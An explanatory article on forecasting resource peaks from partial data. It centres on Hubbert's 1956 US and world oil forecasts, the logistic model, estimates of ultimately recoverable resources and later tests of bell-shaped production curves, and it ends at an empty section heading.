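# Forecasting resource peaks from regional or partial data

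## What a peak forecast is and how a part is used to predict the whole

A peak forecast is an estimate of the year when production or use of something will reach its maximum. Geologists and economists have made such forecasts for oil, coal, phosphate rock and fish catches, and AI researchers have recently made similar ones for the text and computing power that go into AI models. Complete worldwide records rarely exist, so forecasters tend to start with one part of the world, often a country with a long run of statistics, and apply the result to the rest.

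The best-known example comes from American oil. M. King Hubbert was a geologist at the oil company Shell. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, forecast that crude oil output in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and that world output would peak about 2000. US output did peak in 1970 and then fell for 38 years, as Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, concedes in an otherwise hostile history. World output kept growing, and reached 34 billion barrels in 2018. So one author, using one method in one paper, looked right about the country and wrong about the world. (US output passed its 1970 level in 2018 as well, so even the American success was temporary.)

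### Stocks, flows and peaks

A peak is the maximum of a flow, the amount that people produce or use per year. The flow draws on a stock, the amount that exists or that people can recover. Popular accounts of "running out" of oil misunderstand peak forecasts because they focus on the stock. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* (2009) calls the date of final exhaustion largely irrelevant to the debate about peak oil.

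Hubbert's coal figures show how much earlier production can peak than the date when the resource would run out at current output. He estimated the world's recoverable coal at about 2,500 billion tonnes, enough to last some 1,250 years at the output of the mid-1950s. But he put the peak of production around 2150, because he assumed that yearly output would first triple. The higher the assumed maximum, the earlier the peak would have been.

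Forecasters define the stock in more than one way. *Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009) uses *resource* for all the oil that geologists estimate to exist in a region, including oil that nobody could extract at a profit. *Reserves* are the smaller quantity in known fields that companies can extract with present technology and under present economic conditions. "Proved" reserves have a high chance of recovery, commonly 90 percent or more, while "proved and probable" reserves need only about an even chance. The *ultimately recoverable resource*, or URR, is the total that a region will ever yield, including past output. Hubbert called this quantity "ultimate potential reserves", which is easy to confuse with reserves in the ordinary sense.

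American figures from the start of 1956 show why the distinction between proved reserves and URR matters. Companies had already produced 52.5 billion barrels of crude and held 30 billion in proved reserves. Hubbert's preferred estimate of URR was 150 billion, so 67.5 billion barrels, nearly half of the total, had been neither produced nor proved. Dividing the proved reserves by the 2.42 billion barrels produced in 1955 gives about twelve years. That figure measures the industry's inventory at the time, but it doesn't predict when production would peak or end.

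Stock and flow must also refer to the same substance. Natural gas wells yield liquids as a by-product, and some statistics count these liquids as oil. Hubbert's production curves covered only crude oil, so he scaled another geologist's estimate of 170 billion barrels for all liquid hydrocarbons down to 144 billion barrels of crude before comparing it with his own URR.

The *peak* is the year in which the flow reaches the highest value it will ever have. Nobody can identify it with certainty until production has ended for good, because output can pass an earlier maximum even after a long decline. Ohio's oil output reached a high about 1896, declined for decades, and exceeded that high in 2019, according to Deming. Many regions also have a *plateau*, a run of years around the peak in which output stays above some chosen percentage of the maximum.

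### The logistic model

In 1956 Hubbert started from two facts about any finite stock: output begins at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a curve of yearly output over time equals everything the region ever produces, which cannot exceed the stock. An estimate of the URR therefore fixes the area, and the record to date fixes the left-hand side of the curve.

Hubbert then drew the rest of the production curve on a grid. Each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels, so an ultimately recoverable resource (URR) of 150 billion barrels limited the area under the curve to six rectangles. Past production had filled slightly more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak was still to come, but the curve also had to include a long decline because oil comes out of depleted fields slowly. Hubbert thought it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions and peaked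 much later than 1965.

The area argument says nothing about the exact shape, and Hubbert allowed for "one or several maxima". To get a formula, one has to assume more. The usual choice is the logistic model, in which cumulative output follows an S-shaped curve:

Q(t) = U / (1 + exp(−k(t − tp)))

Here Q is everything produced up to year t, U is the URR, tp is the peak year, and k sets how steep the curve is. Yearly output is the slope of this curve:

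P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

While Q is small compared with U, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows at a rate of about k per year. As Q approaches U, the bracket and output both fall toward zero. The product of Q and the bracket is largest when Q = U/2, so output peaks at kU/4, when half of the URR has been extracted. The curve is symmetric about this single peak.

If Q0 is cumulative output today, solving the first equation for tp gives the time that remains until the peak:

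years to peak = ln(U/Q0 − 1) / k

For the United States, Q0 was 52.5 billion barrels at the start of 1956. A k of 0.07 is reasonable, because with U = 150 it implies output of 2.39 billion barrels a year at that date, close to the actual 2.42 billion for 1955. Hubbert also tried a URR of 200 billion barrels to see how much difference an extra 50 billion would make. The table gives both cases, and a third in which k is slightly lower so that the larger stock also matches actual output.

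| URR (billion barrels) | k | Implied output, start of 1956 (billion barrels a year) | Years to peak | Peak | Output at peak (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.07 | 2.39 | 8.8 | late 1964 | 2.63 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 2.71 | 14.8 | late 1970 | 3.50 |
| 200 | 0.0625 | 2.42 | 16.5 | mid-1972 | 3.13 |

With k held at 0.07, the peaks fall near 1965 and 1971. A third more oil delays the peak by about six years, or nearly eight if one adjusts k to fit the data. The peaks are also broad. On a logistic curve with k = 0.07, output stays within 5 percent of its maximum for about 13 years, while cumulative output rises from 39 to 61 percent of the URR. Someone watching the yearly figures would have trouble telling the peak year from the years around it.

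This calculation is a reconstruction of the 1956 forecast. Deming points out that Hubbert drew the curves by hand, although *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* and many other accounts describe the forecast as the product of a logistic curve. Richard Duncan, another oil forecaster, made a similar point in a letter to the Oil & Gas Journal, *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*. He noted that the American curve in the paper is not symmetric about its 1970 peak, whereas a logistic curve would have to be. According to Sorrell and colleagues, Hubbert first referred to the logistic model in 1959 and published a formal derivation only in 1982. The formula gives dates close to those he drew by hand because both use the same stock, the same past output and a similar rate of growth.

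### How much a larger stock delays the peak

Suppose that the true stock turns out to be m times the estimate. The delay is then

ln((mU/Q0 − 1) / (U/Q0 − 1)) / k

Early in the curve, U/Q0 is large, so the two −1 terms hardly matter and the expression reduces to about ln(m)/k. At k = 0.07, doubling the stock delays the peak by about ten years, and multiplying it by ten delays the peak by about 33 years. This is because output growing exponentially at 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, so a doubled stock lasts for roughly one more doubling of output.

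Hubbert estimated that the world had used about 7 percent of its oil and gas by 1956, early enough for the short formula to work. At that stage, doubling the stock would delay the peak by 10.4 years under the exact formula and 9.9 under the short one. The short formula is less accurate for the United States, which had already produced 35 percent of the smaller URR. For a third more oil, it gives a delay of four years, while the exact formula gives six.

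By the same algebra, adding one billion barrels to the URR (U) delays the peak by about 1/(k(U − Q0)) years. World cumulative output of conventional oil (Q0) was 1,128 billion barrels by the end of 2007. With illustrative values of 3,000 billion barrels for U and 0.05 for k, the delay is about four days. Sorrell and colleagues likewise found that an extra billion barrels would postpone the world peak by only a few days. For comparison, they put the United Kingdom's entire output to date at about 24 billion barrels.

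Forecasters like that the peak date changes little with the stock estimate, since this seems to protect the date from errors in that estimate. One drawback is that a correct date is weak evidence for the stock estimate behind it, because very different stocks give similar dates. By Deming's figures, the United States had produced 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021, well above even the larger estimate of ultimately recoverable oil that Hubbert had used to predict a 1970 peak.

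The other drawback is that the date depends heavily on k. For a region that has used 7 percent of its URR, the peak is 37 years away if k is 0.07, 52 years away if k is 0.05, and 86 years away if k is 0.03. Lowering k from 0.07 to 0.05 delays the peak more than doubling the stock would. And k can change within a few years, because it depends on demand, prices and investment rather than being fixed by geology.

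### From the part to the whole

The "part" in a peak forecast can be one of three kinds. It may be a territory, such as Texas or the United States. It may be a group of producers or users. For example, about 100 of the world's roughly 70,000 oil fields supply half of its crude, so a forecaster could cover half of the supply by following only those fields. Or it may be a sample of records, such as the reserve figures that governments and companies choose to publish. A forecast can be partial in more than one of these ways, such as when it uses the published records of a few large countries.

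Forecasters have also used data on the parts to predict the whole in several ways. Hubbert applied the same graphical method first to a stock estimate for the world and then to one for the United States, and later readers took the American result as a reason to trust the method elsewhere. Duncan and his colleagues modelled each major oil-producing nation separately and added up the forecasts. A looser argument is that the world must be about to peak because some regions already have.

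Even within a single region, extrapolation works only under certain conditions. Sorrell and colleagues recommend it for areas with uniform geology and a history of largely unrestricted exploration. They add that a past trend gives a reliable URR only if physical depletion outweighs technical, economic and political influences, and continues to do so. The step to the world asks for more, because the places outside the sample have to behave like the places inside it. The American peak of 1970 could not test that, whatever it showed about American oil. Written out in full, the inference from part to whole has six premises:

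1. The resource and its yearly output have the same definition in the part, in the whole and throughout the period.
2. The estimate of the recoverable stock is stable, so that new discoveries, prices and techniques will not change it much.
3. Output follows a regular curve with a single peak.
4. The regions or groups behind the forecast are representative of those that it leaves out.
5. The records of past output and remaining stock are sound.
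6. The cause that makes output decline in the part also acts on the whole.

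## Hubbert's 1956 forecasts for the United States and the world

Hubbert applied the same method to American and world oil, but he knew much more about American oil than about the world's, and the United States was much further into its production history.

### The two stock estimates

Both estimates started from the work of L. G. Weeks, a geologist at the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey who had studied the world's sedimentary basins. Weeks expected the land area of the United States to eventually yield 110 billion barrels of crude. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because two decades of improving recovery suggested that Weeks's figure was somewhat low. He then added 20 billion for offshore fields, rounding up from the 17 billion estimated by federal and Californian geologists, for a total of 150 billion. His alternative estimate of 200 billion included another 50 billion as a safety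 margin, which he pointed out was equal to eight fields the size of East Texas.

Weeks had estimated that the world had 610 billion barrels under land and 400 billion under the continental shelves. His total included 155 billion for the Middle East, but by 1956 companies had probably proved reserves of 200 billion or more there. Hubbert raised the Middle Eastern figure to 375 billion, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, and put the world total at about 1,250 billion. Nearly a third of his world total therefore came from a region where the estimate had more than doubled within a few years. Yet he tried a larger alternative estimate only for the United States, where the data were better.

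Others had published much higher figures. According to Deming, the geologist A. I. Levorsen told a United Nations conference in 1949 that the world had 1,500 billion barrels still to discover. In 1956 the US Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels a reasonable total for the United States.

With the Interior figure of 300 billion barrels as the URR and k at 0.07, the logistic formula puts the American peak in 1978. Lowering k to match the output of 1955 moves the peak to late 1983. The Interior figure would therefore have given a worse date for the 1970 peak than 150 or 200 billion, even though it has so far proved a far better estimate of the stock. The country has now produced about 258 billion barrels and produces roughly 5 billion a year.

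### The two curves

Because 35 percent of the smaller stock had already been used, Hubbert had little freedom in drawing the American curve. He expected output to fall after the peak about as fast as it had risen.

The world had used only about 7 percent of its oil and gas. Many curves with an area of 1,250 billion barrels under them fit such a short record, so Hubbert had to choose the height of the peak. He assumed that output would rise to about two and a half times its level in the mid-1950s, or roughly 12.5 billion barrels a year, which put the peak at about 2000. A different maximum would have moved the date, as with his coal forecast.

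Hubbert's assumption implied that growth in world crude output would slow sharply, from the 7 percent a year he had measured during its exponential phase to about 2 percent, enough for output to rise two and a half times over 44 years. At the old rate, annual output would have reached 12.5 billion barrels in about 1969. It passed that level in 1967, so the world forecast had gone wrong 33 years before its peak date.

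If Hubbert had used the logistic formula with k = 0.07, he would have put the world peak in about 1993, at 22 billion barrels a year. World output in 1993 was 22 billion barrels, according to official figures in TeachEngineering's *World Oil Consumption Over Time Datasheet (Advanced)*. The match is a coincidence, because output had reached that level by a very different path and was about to rise further.

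### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the 1956 forecasts with what has happened since. The peak heights for oil are approximate because Hubbert gave them only as curves on a graph.

| | Forecast in 1956 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| US crude, peak year | About 1965, or 1970 with the larger stock | A high in 1970, which output passed in 2018 |
| US crude, maximum output | About 3.0 billion barrels a year with the larger stock | 3.5 billion in 1970, 5.0 billion in 2025 |
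| US crude, total recovery | 150 or 200 billion barrels | About 258 billion by the end of 2025 |
| World crude, peak year | About 2000 | Output was about a quarter higher in 2025 than in 2000 |
| World crude, maximum output | About 12.5 billion barrels a year | 25 billion in 2000, 31 billion in 2025 |
| US natural gas, peak year | About 1970 | Record output in 2025 |
| US natural gas, maximum output | About 14 trillion cubic feet a year | 39 trillion in 2025 |

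#### American oil

Hubbert's preferred forecast, that US oil output would peak in 1965, was wrong. Output rose 23 percent, from 7.8 million barrels a day in 1965 to 9.6 million in 1970, according to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*. His famous forecast of a 1970 peak used a larger estimate of recoverable oil, but actual output at the 1970 peak was still about a sixth above his curve.

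The decline was also much slower than he expected. Between 1970 and 2008 output fell by an average of 1.7 percent a year, to a low of 1.8 billion barrels. The logistic version of his forecast gives about 0.9 billion barrels for 2008 with the larger stock, and less than 0.5 billion with the smaller one. Part of the difference is oil from Alaska, which supplied 0.25 billion barrels that year. Hubbert had allowed for a slower decline if companies learned to recover more oil from old fields.

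The same table shows that, before the shale boom, American producers had already extracted nearly as much oil as Hubbert's larger estimate of the total stock, 200 billion barrels. Adding its yearly figures to the 52.5 billion barrels that the country had produced by 1956, and interpolating for the years it omits, gives about 197 billion barrels by the end of 2008. Producers were still extracting 1.8 billion barrels a year, so they would probably have passed 200 billion in 2010 without any oil from shale.

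Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping fluid into a well at high pressure. This let them produce oil from shale and other rocks that release very little through an ordinary well. EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026) credits shale with reversing the decline in 2008. In an older EIA table, however, offshore wells supplied more than half of the increase between 2008 and 2010, which suggests that shale was not solely responsible at first.

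Shale had a far larger effect in the following years. Output reached 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, above the 1970 level. EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* gives 4.49 billion for 2019, 4.13 billion for 2021, and 4.83 billion for 2024. In 2025 the country averaged 13.6 million barrels a day, or about 5.0 billion for the year, the highest output of any country on record. The Permian region of Texas and New Mexico supplied 6.6 million barrels a day of this, about as much as the entire United States produced in 1955.

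Deming writes that production in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert had thought most likely, and more than 6 times his upper bound. These multiples make sense only as comparisons with the height of each curve in 2019. By then, about half a century into the forecast decline, the curves Hubbert drew would have fallen to roughly 0.35 and 0.75 billion barrels a year. Output in 2019 was only about one and a half times the peak of the larger curve.

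#### World oil

World output was 20 billion barrels in 1973, the first year in the TeachEngineering series. It reached 62.7 million barrels a day in 1979, fell by 15 percent over the next four years, and did not exceed the 1979 level until 1996. For most of that time, someone with only the production figures could not have ruled out 1979 as the world peak. In 2000, the year Hubbert forecast for the peak, output was 25 billion barrels, twice the maximum he forecast.

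More recent totals depend heavily on what counts as oil. Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* (2026) reports figures from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, that put world output in 2025 at 85.8 million barrels a day of crude and condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas and usually counts as crude. The total was 100.6 million with natural gas liquids such as ethane and propane. These rates equal 31 and 37 billion barrels a year. Working back from the Energy Institute's average growth rates gives just under 30 billion barrels for 2015 without gas liquids, and about 34 billion with them.

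Deming's world comparison seems to mix these definitions. His 21.7 billion barrels for 1977 closely matches the EIA's figure for crude alone. His 34 billion for 2018 equals 93 million barrels a day. That is more than the Energy Institute's total for crude and condensate even in 2025, so it probably includes gas liquids. World crude output has risen greatly since 1977 under either definition, but his comparison overstates the increase.

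World output is falling in 2026. Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026) reports that the EIA expects crude output to average 76.1 million barrels a day this year, down from 79.0 million in 2025 by the agency's count, and to recover to 80.9 million in 2027. The conflict in the Middle East caused the fall, and at its worst in May had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency also forecasts a fall in world oil supply followed by a larger rebound. But American crude output is on course to rise again, to 13.9 million barrels a day.

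#### American natural gas

Hubbert had no direct estimate of how much gas remained undiscovered, so he inferred it from his estimate for oil. In 1955 the United States produced 4,200 cubic feet of gas for every barrel of crude, while its proved reserves held 7,500 cubic feet per barrel. He multiplied each ratio by the 97.5 billion barrels of oil he expected the country still to produce, then added past gas production, which gave totals of 540 and 860 trillion cubic feet. He trusted the higher figure more because reserves were a much larger sample than a single year's output, and he adopted a published estimate close to it, 850 trillion.

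This procedure carried any error in the oil estimate into the gas estimate. With 200 billion barrels of oil, the higher ratio would have given about 1,240 trillion cubic feet of gas, but Hubbert did not draw a gas curve for that case. His only gas curve peaked at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970. American gas output reached a record 39 trillion cubic feet in 2025, according to EIA data in JM Financial Services' *US Crude oil production sets a record 13.6 million barrels per day* (2026). At that rate, producers would extract the total stock Hubbert estimated in 22 years.

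### Ohio and Illinois

Hubbert supported his method with the histories of two older producing states. Ohio's output began to climb steeply in 1884, peaked three times between 1890 and 1900, and then declined slowly for decades. By 1956 the cycle looked complete except for the end of the tail.

Illinois had already been through two production cycles. Glacial deposits cover almost the whole state, so the first prospectors had only scattered outcrops to guide them. They found most of the fields this method could find within about five years of 1905, and output from those fields then fell for 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with the seismograph, which maps buried rock layers by recording how vibrations travel through them. Output rose again and peaked in 1940, at roughly four times the first peak, according to Deming.

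Hubbert expected a third cycle of oil production in Illinois. The state had produced 1.8 billion barrels by mid-1955, and state geologists expected another 1.5 billion from existing fields, two-thirds of it by pumping water into the reservoirs. They thought deeper, unexplored rocks might hold up to a billion more. Hubbert rounded the total to 4 billion and concluded that the third cycle would yield about as much oil as the first two together, with little chance of a fourth.

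For Illinois, then, Hubbert let what he knew about exploration determine the number of peaks. For the United States, he drew only one.

Deming objects that Hubbert assumed, without justification, that national production would follow the pattern of Ohio rather than Illinois. The objection is a good one, because a forecaster in 1930 who fitted a single curve to the Illinois record would have missed the larger of its two cycles, which he could not have predicted from the production figures. Ohio also stopped fitting the single-peak pattern in 2019, when its output passed the old high.

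Deming also argues that Hubbert's method could never predict anything, because Hubbert admitted that a production curve may have "one or more maxima". This goes too far, because a correct and fairly tight limit on the stock would rule out many futures, however many peaks the curve had. If only 200 billion barrels had been recoverable in the United States, about 3 billion would have remained after 2008, less than the country produced in 2018 alone. American production could go through a second cycle because the recoverable stock was much larger than Hubbert thought.

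In practice, though, the two errors are hard to separate, because a new technique can make both the stock estimate too low and the single curve wrong. Illinois had a second peak because the seismograph helped companies find more oil, and the United States had one because fracturing let them extract more. The only technical advances Hubbert considered for the country as a whole were gradual improvements in recovery from known reservoirs, which he thought too slow to affect the peak date within 10 or 15 years. That was a reasonable view of the years up to 1970, but it could not justify a curve that extended into the next century.

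### Does shale oil refute the forecast?

Deming considers Hubbert's theory "effectively falsified" because American oil output rose after 2008 and set a new record in 2018. He thinks people had mistaken a 38-year trend for proof of a law, and he cites a posthumous tribute to Hubbert from the National Academy of Sciences that called the theory a "mathematical proof".

Defenders reply that Hubbert was forecasting something narrower. An article in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, says he analysed the 48 conterminous states, which exclude Alaska and Hawaii, and assumed the technology of his time. It also says he predicted a peak in the early 1970s, later than the dates in his paper. Other defenders limit the forecast to conventional oil, which flows to an ordinary well without large-scale fracturing.

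Hubbert's text offers some support for both parts of this defence. His stock estimate for the United States has no entry for Alaska, which did not become a state until 1959. He also wrote that his reserve figures covered oil "capable of being extracted by present techniques". However, the two restrictions affect the verdict very differently.

Leaving out Alaska makes the years after 1970 fit Hubbert's curve better. Total American output rose from 8.1 million barrels a day in 1976 to 9.0 million in 1985, which looks like the start of a second cycle. Over those years, Alaskan output grew by almost 1.7 million barrels a day, while output in the lower 48 fell by 0.8 million. But leaving out Alaska does not account for the shale boom, which took place almost entirely in the lower 48. Those states produced 4.32 billion barrels in 2019, compared with 3.43 billion in 1970.

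Leaving out shale does change the result. Official statistics do not divide current output neatly into conventional and unconventional oil, but the regional figures in EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) allow a rough check. The lower 48 and the Gulf of Mexico together produced 13.2 million barrels a day in 2025. The Permian, Eagle Ford and Bakken regions, where shale drilling dominates, supplied about 9.0 million of this, leaving 4.2 million from elsewhere. Even if a third of those three regions' output were conventional, total conventional output would be only about 7.2 million barrels a day, compared with 9.4 million in 1970.

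A wider definition of oil, however, makes Hubbert's forecast look less accurate. With natural gas liquids included, American output passed its 1970 high in 2014, four years before crude alone did, according to *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (Vehicle Technologies Office, 2019).

| Definition of oil | Output in 1970 (billion barrels) | Later output (billion barrels) | Does the 1970 peak stand? |
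|---|---|---|---|
| Crude and condensate, whole country | 3.5 | 4.0 in 2018, 5.0 in 2025 | No, output passed it in 2018 |
| Crude and condensate, lower 48 | 3.4 | 4.3 in 2019, 4.7 in 2024 | No |
| Crude, condensate and gas liquids, whole country | 4.1 | 4.3 in 2014, 5.6 in 2018 | No, output passed it in 2014 |
| Conventional crude, lower 48 | About 3.4 | About 2.6 in 2025, on the generous assumption above | Yes, so far |

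The last definition keeps the predicted date correct but makes the forecast much less useful. Shale oil is crude oil, refiners buy it as crude, and it reduces the need for imports just as conventional crude does. Anyone using the 1956 paper to plan for the next century would have wanted to know how much crude the country could produce by any method. Limiting the forecast strictly to 1956 technology would also exclude much of the oil companies now produce from deep water in the Gulf of Mexico, yet the forecast's defenders usually count that oil as conventional.

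Hubbert's categories do not settle the matter either, because he had no separate category for the oil that the shale boom's wells in Texas and North Dakota produce, which was already liquid underground. He listed American "oil shale" separately from crude, with an estimated yield of 1,000 billion barrels, but oil shale is a rock containing solid organic matter, which producers must heat to make oil.

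His conclusions suggest that he meant the broader claim. He warned of a growing gap between the nation's demand and its ability to produce oil and gas from "naturally occurring accumulations", and he expected that other fuels would have to fill it. The oil in the Permian shales is also a natural accumulation. On that reading, he was right about American output for several decades, as much because of imports and prices as because of geology, but wrong about how much oil the country could eventually produce.

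## Stock estimates and the shape of regional curves

In 1956 Hubbert started from other geologists' stock estimates, but from 1962 he also estimated the stock himself from past output and discoveries. Later forecasters adopted this approach because it is simple and production figures are easy to obtain. It relies on two of the six premises: that output follows one regular curve, and that forecasters can work out the region's total yield from the early part of that curve.

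### How well a bell curve fits

Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, compared the bell curve with five other models on 139 oil production histories from American states, groups of states, countries and continents. The longest history ran from 1859 to 2004. Three of the six models were symmetric: a Gaussian bell curve (which closely resembles the logistic one), a linear rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall. The other three used the same shapes but let output fall at a different rate than it rose.

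A model with an extra parameter nearly always fits better, so Brandt scored the models with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity:

AICc = N ln(SSE/N) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(N − K − 1)

Here N is the number of years of data, SSE is the sum of the squared errors and K is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest score is preferred, and the gap between two models' scores gives their relative odds. Brandt required a probability above 99 percent, which corresponds to a gap of about 9.2 points. This standard is weaker than it sounds because the formula treats each year's error as independent, and errors in a production series tend to persist for years.

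When the gap was smaller, Brandt inspected the errors by eye. For Hungary, the score gave the bell curve an 80 percent probability against straight lines, but the straight lines fitted better at the peak. He chose the bell curve and conceded that others might not.

Brandt excluded sixteen of the 139 histories from the comparison. Two of these, New England and Washington state, had almost no data, and the other fourteen had peaks decades apart or output too erratic for a single-cycle model to be meaningful. The fourteen included Ohio and Illinois, the two states Hubbert had used to illustrate his method. The excluded regions supplied only about 3 percent of the world's oil in 2004, but Brandt classed six more as borderline, among them Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and the former Soviet Union. Together, the excluded and borderline regions supplied 36 percent. A single cycle is therefore a rather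 poor description of some of the producers that matter most to a world forecast.

When compared only with other symmetric models, the bell curve fitted best in 59 of the remaining 123 regions, while the straight lines and the exponential fitted best in 26 each. Only 74 regions had enough data from after the peak to test the asymmetric models. Brandt could not identify a best model in seven of them, and the table shows how many of the other 67 each model fitted best.

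| Shape | Decline mirrors the rise | Decline differs from the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 5 | 14 |
| Straight lines | 6 | 10 |
| Exponential | 7 | 25 |

In these 74 regions, output rose by a median of 7.8 percent a year before the peak and fell by a median of 2.6 percent a year after it. The rise was faster than the fall in 67 of them. At the median rates, output doubles in about nine years and halves in about 27. Brandt thought this should comfort people who feared a sudden collapse in supply.

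The United States had an unusually symmetric curve. Its rates of rise and fall differed by 2.4 percentage points, compared with a median difference of 5.2. Brandt concluded that Hubbert would almost certainly have been less accurate if he had studied another region. Brandt also thought Hubbert could still have won his reputation using straight lines, which fit the American record extremely well too.

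The 139 histories overlap, since Ohio's oil also counts towards the Midwest and the United States, so they provide fewer than 139 independent tests. Brandt tested only how well each model fit past production. He thought a symmetric curve might still be better for forecasting, because before the peak there are no data on the decline, and the simplest guess is that output will fall as fast as it rose. His results suggest that this guess would usually be too pessimistic, and he mentions a somewhat gentler decline as an alternative.

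### The central-limit argument

Jean Laherrère, a petroleum consultant formerly at the French oil company Total, gave a reason to expect production to follow a bell curve in *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000). He appealed to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Output from a single field is usually lopsided, but Laherrère argued that the combined output of enough fields is symmetric.

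Laherrère (2005), in *Forecasting production from discovery*, applied this to the lower 48 states, where he counted more than 20,000 producers "acting in random". He used the same argument to explain exceptions such as Alaska and the North Sea, which depended on a few giant fields that started up together once companies had built the pipelines.

Brandt replied that oil producers are not independent, because they respond to the same prices, transport costs and regulations, and national governments can raise or lower their output together. He also objected that the theorem usually concerns how often a measured value occurs, such as the number of children of a given height, whereas a production curve shows output per year.

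To illustrate the second objection, suppose that a country has ten thousand short-lived fields, half of which start producing around 1920 and half around 1980. Its total output will have two humps. Another ten thousand fields with the same starting dates would make both humps taller without merging them. The shape depends on when companies open the fields, which the central limit theorem does not address.

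Texas illustrates how a common cause can move a peak. Hubbert's 1956 estimate of 60 billion barrels for the state's oil was close to the 64 billion that Laherrère gave in 2005. But Hubbert forecast a peak in 1965, when output was in fact at a low point, and it peaked in 1972. Laherrère attributed this to proration, the state's limits on production, which he says allowed wells to operate only eight days a month. A good stock estimate therefore did not guarantee a good date. For Texas gas, Hubbert correctly forecast a peak in 1970, but output that year was 50% higher than he had forecast, and Laherrère's estimate of the total was nearly 50% higher than his.

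If random variations canceled out, larger regions should fit the bell curve better than small ones. Brandt checked this by dividing each region's typical error by its average output and comparing the result with the region's size. Size explained almost none of the variation, with an R² of 0.037 when he measured size by cumulative output and 0.013 when he measured it by area.

Laherrère could answer that the single curve was never meant for continents, since he restricted it to regions with many fields, undisturbed exploration and a single geological domain. But a territory with thousands of fields usually spans many geological domains. The lower 48 states do, so his conditions, applied strictly, would exclude his own best example.

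Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, reviewed the wider literature for the UK Energy Research Centre and found it especially hard to justify arguments that use the central limit theorem to explain bell-shaped production curves. Many production histories are roughly bell-shaped, but other functions fit them too. The bell curve is therefore a rough empirical pattern with frequent exceptions, and forecasters have no theory for predicting which regions will be exceptions.

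### Reading the stock off the curve

The most popular way of estimating the URR from production data is *Hubbert linearisation*. Dividing the logistic formula for yearly output by cumulative output gives

P/Q = k(1 − Q/U)

If output follows a logistic curve, a plot of P/Q against Q is a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals the URR, U. The forecaster draws a line through the recent points and extends it to the axis. For example, with k at 0.07 and a URR of 200 billion barrels, the ratio is 5.25 percent after 50 billion barrels and 3.5 percent after 100 billion, and a line through those two points reaches zero at 200 billion.

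Assuming that a region peaks when half its oil has been produced gives the wrong URR if the curve is lopsided. Suppose that output grows at Brandt's median rate of 7.8 percent a year, reaches a sharp peak and then falls by 2.6 percent a year. Cumulative output before the peak equals about 13 years of production at the peak rate, and output after it equals about 38 years. The region has then produced only a quarter of its oil when it peaks, so a forecaster who took the peak as the halfway point would underestimate the URR by half. This is only an illustration, since it pairs two medians and assumes a constant rate of decline, but output rose faster than it fell in most of Brandt's regions.

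Before the peak, the choice of formula matters even more. In his 2000 article, Laherrère showed this with American data by looking for the year when output grew fastest. Peak output is 1.5 times that year's output on a logistic curve and 1.65 times on a Gaussian curve, which also peaks later. The Depression and production quotas had disturbed the American record, so he tried three different years.

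| Assumed year of fastest growth | Logistic peak | Logistic URR (billion barrels) | Gaussian peak | Gaussian URR (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1967 | 150 | About 1980 | 250 |
| 1952 | 1970 | 175 | 1983 | 275 |
| 1956 | 1975 | 230 | 1990 | 360 |

The same production history up to about 1960 was therefore compatible with a peak anywhere from 1967 to 1990. Laherrère preferred the logistic results because they matched the actual peak, but the central limit theorem, if it applied, would favour the Gaussian. He also dismissed the Gaussian estimate of 250 billion barrels as too high, although the United States, including Alaska, has since produced more than that.

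The UK Energy Research Centre tested how far such estimates agree with one another, using a commercial database to study ten oil-producing regions, labelled A to J for confidentiality. It counted two estimates as consistent if they differed by less than 20 percent of what the region had produced or discovered by 2007. Hubbert linearisation gave consistent results over time in only four of the ten regions. In Region B, the points fell on three straight lines in different periods. The first line implied a URR of 14 percent of the oil the region had actually produced by 2007, the second 67 percent, and the latest 559 percent. Separating onshore from offshore fields did not solve the problem.

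Fitting curves to discoveries should work better, because companies have to find oil before they can produce it, so the record of discoveries is further advanced. But here, too, a good fit meant little. For Region D, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve, which has a similar S-shape but a slower decline, both had an R² of 0.999. One implied a URR equal to 108 percent of the oil discovered by 2007, and the other 144 percent. In five of the ten regions, the two estimates differed by no more than 10 percent of past discoveries, but the goodness of fit did not reliably show where the choice of curve would matter.

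The Centre also tried *creaming curves*, which plot total discoveries against the number of exploratory wells. Companies tend to find the largest fields early, so the curve should flatten as drilling continues. In four of the ten regions it had not flattened enough to give an estimate. In three others, forecasters could reasonably fit either one curve or two, and fitting two lowered the estimate by an amount that averaged 103 percent of discoveries to date. Only Region I gave consistent estimates with all three methods.

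The logistic model underestimated the stock even for US oil, the standard example of its success. The Centre's logistic fit to output up to 2007 implied a URR of 257 billion barrels for crude and natural gas liquids combined. By the end of 2025, the country had produced about that much crude alone.

### Why estimates of the stock grow

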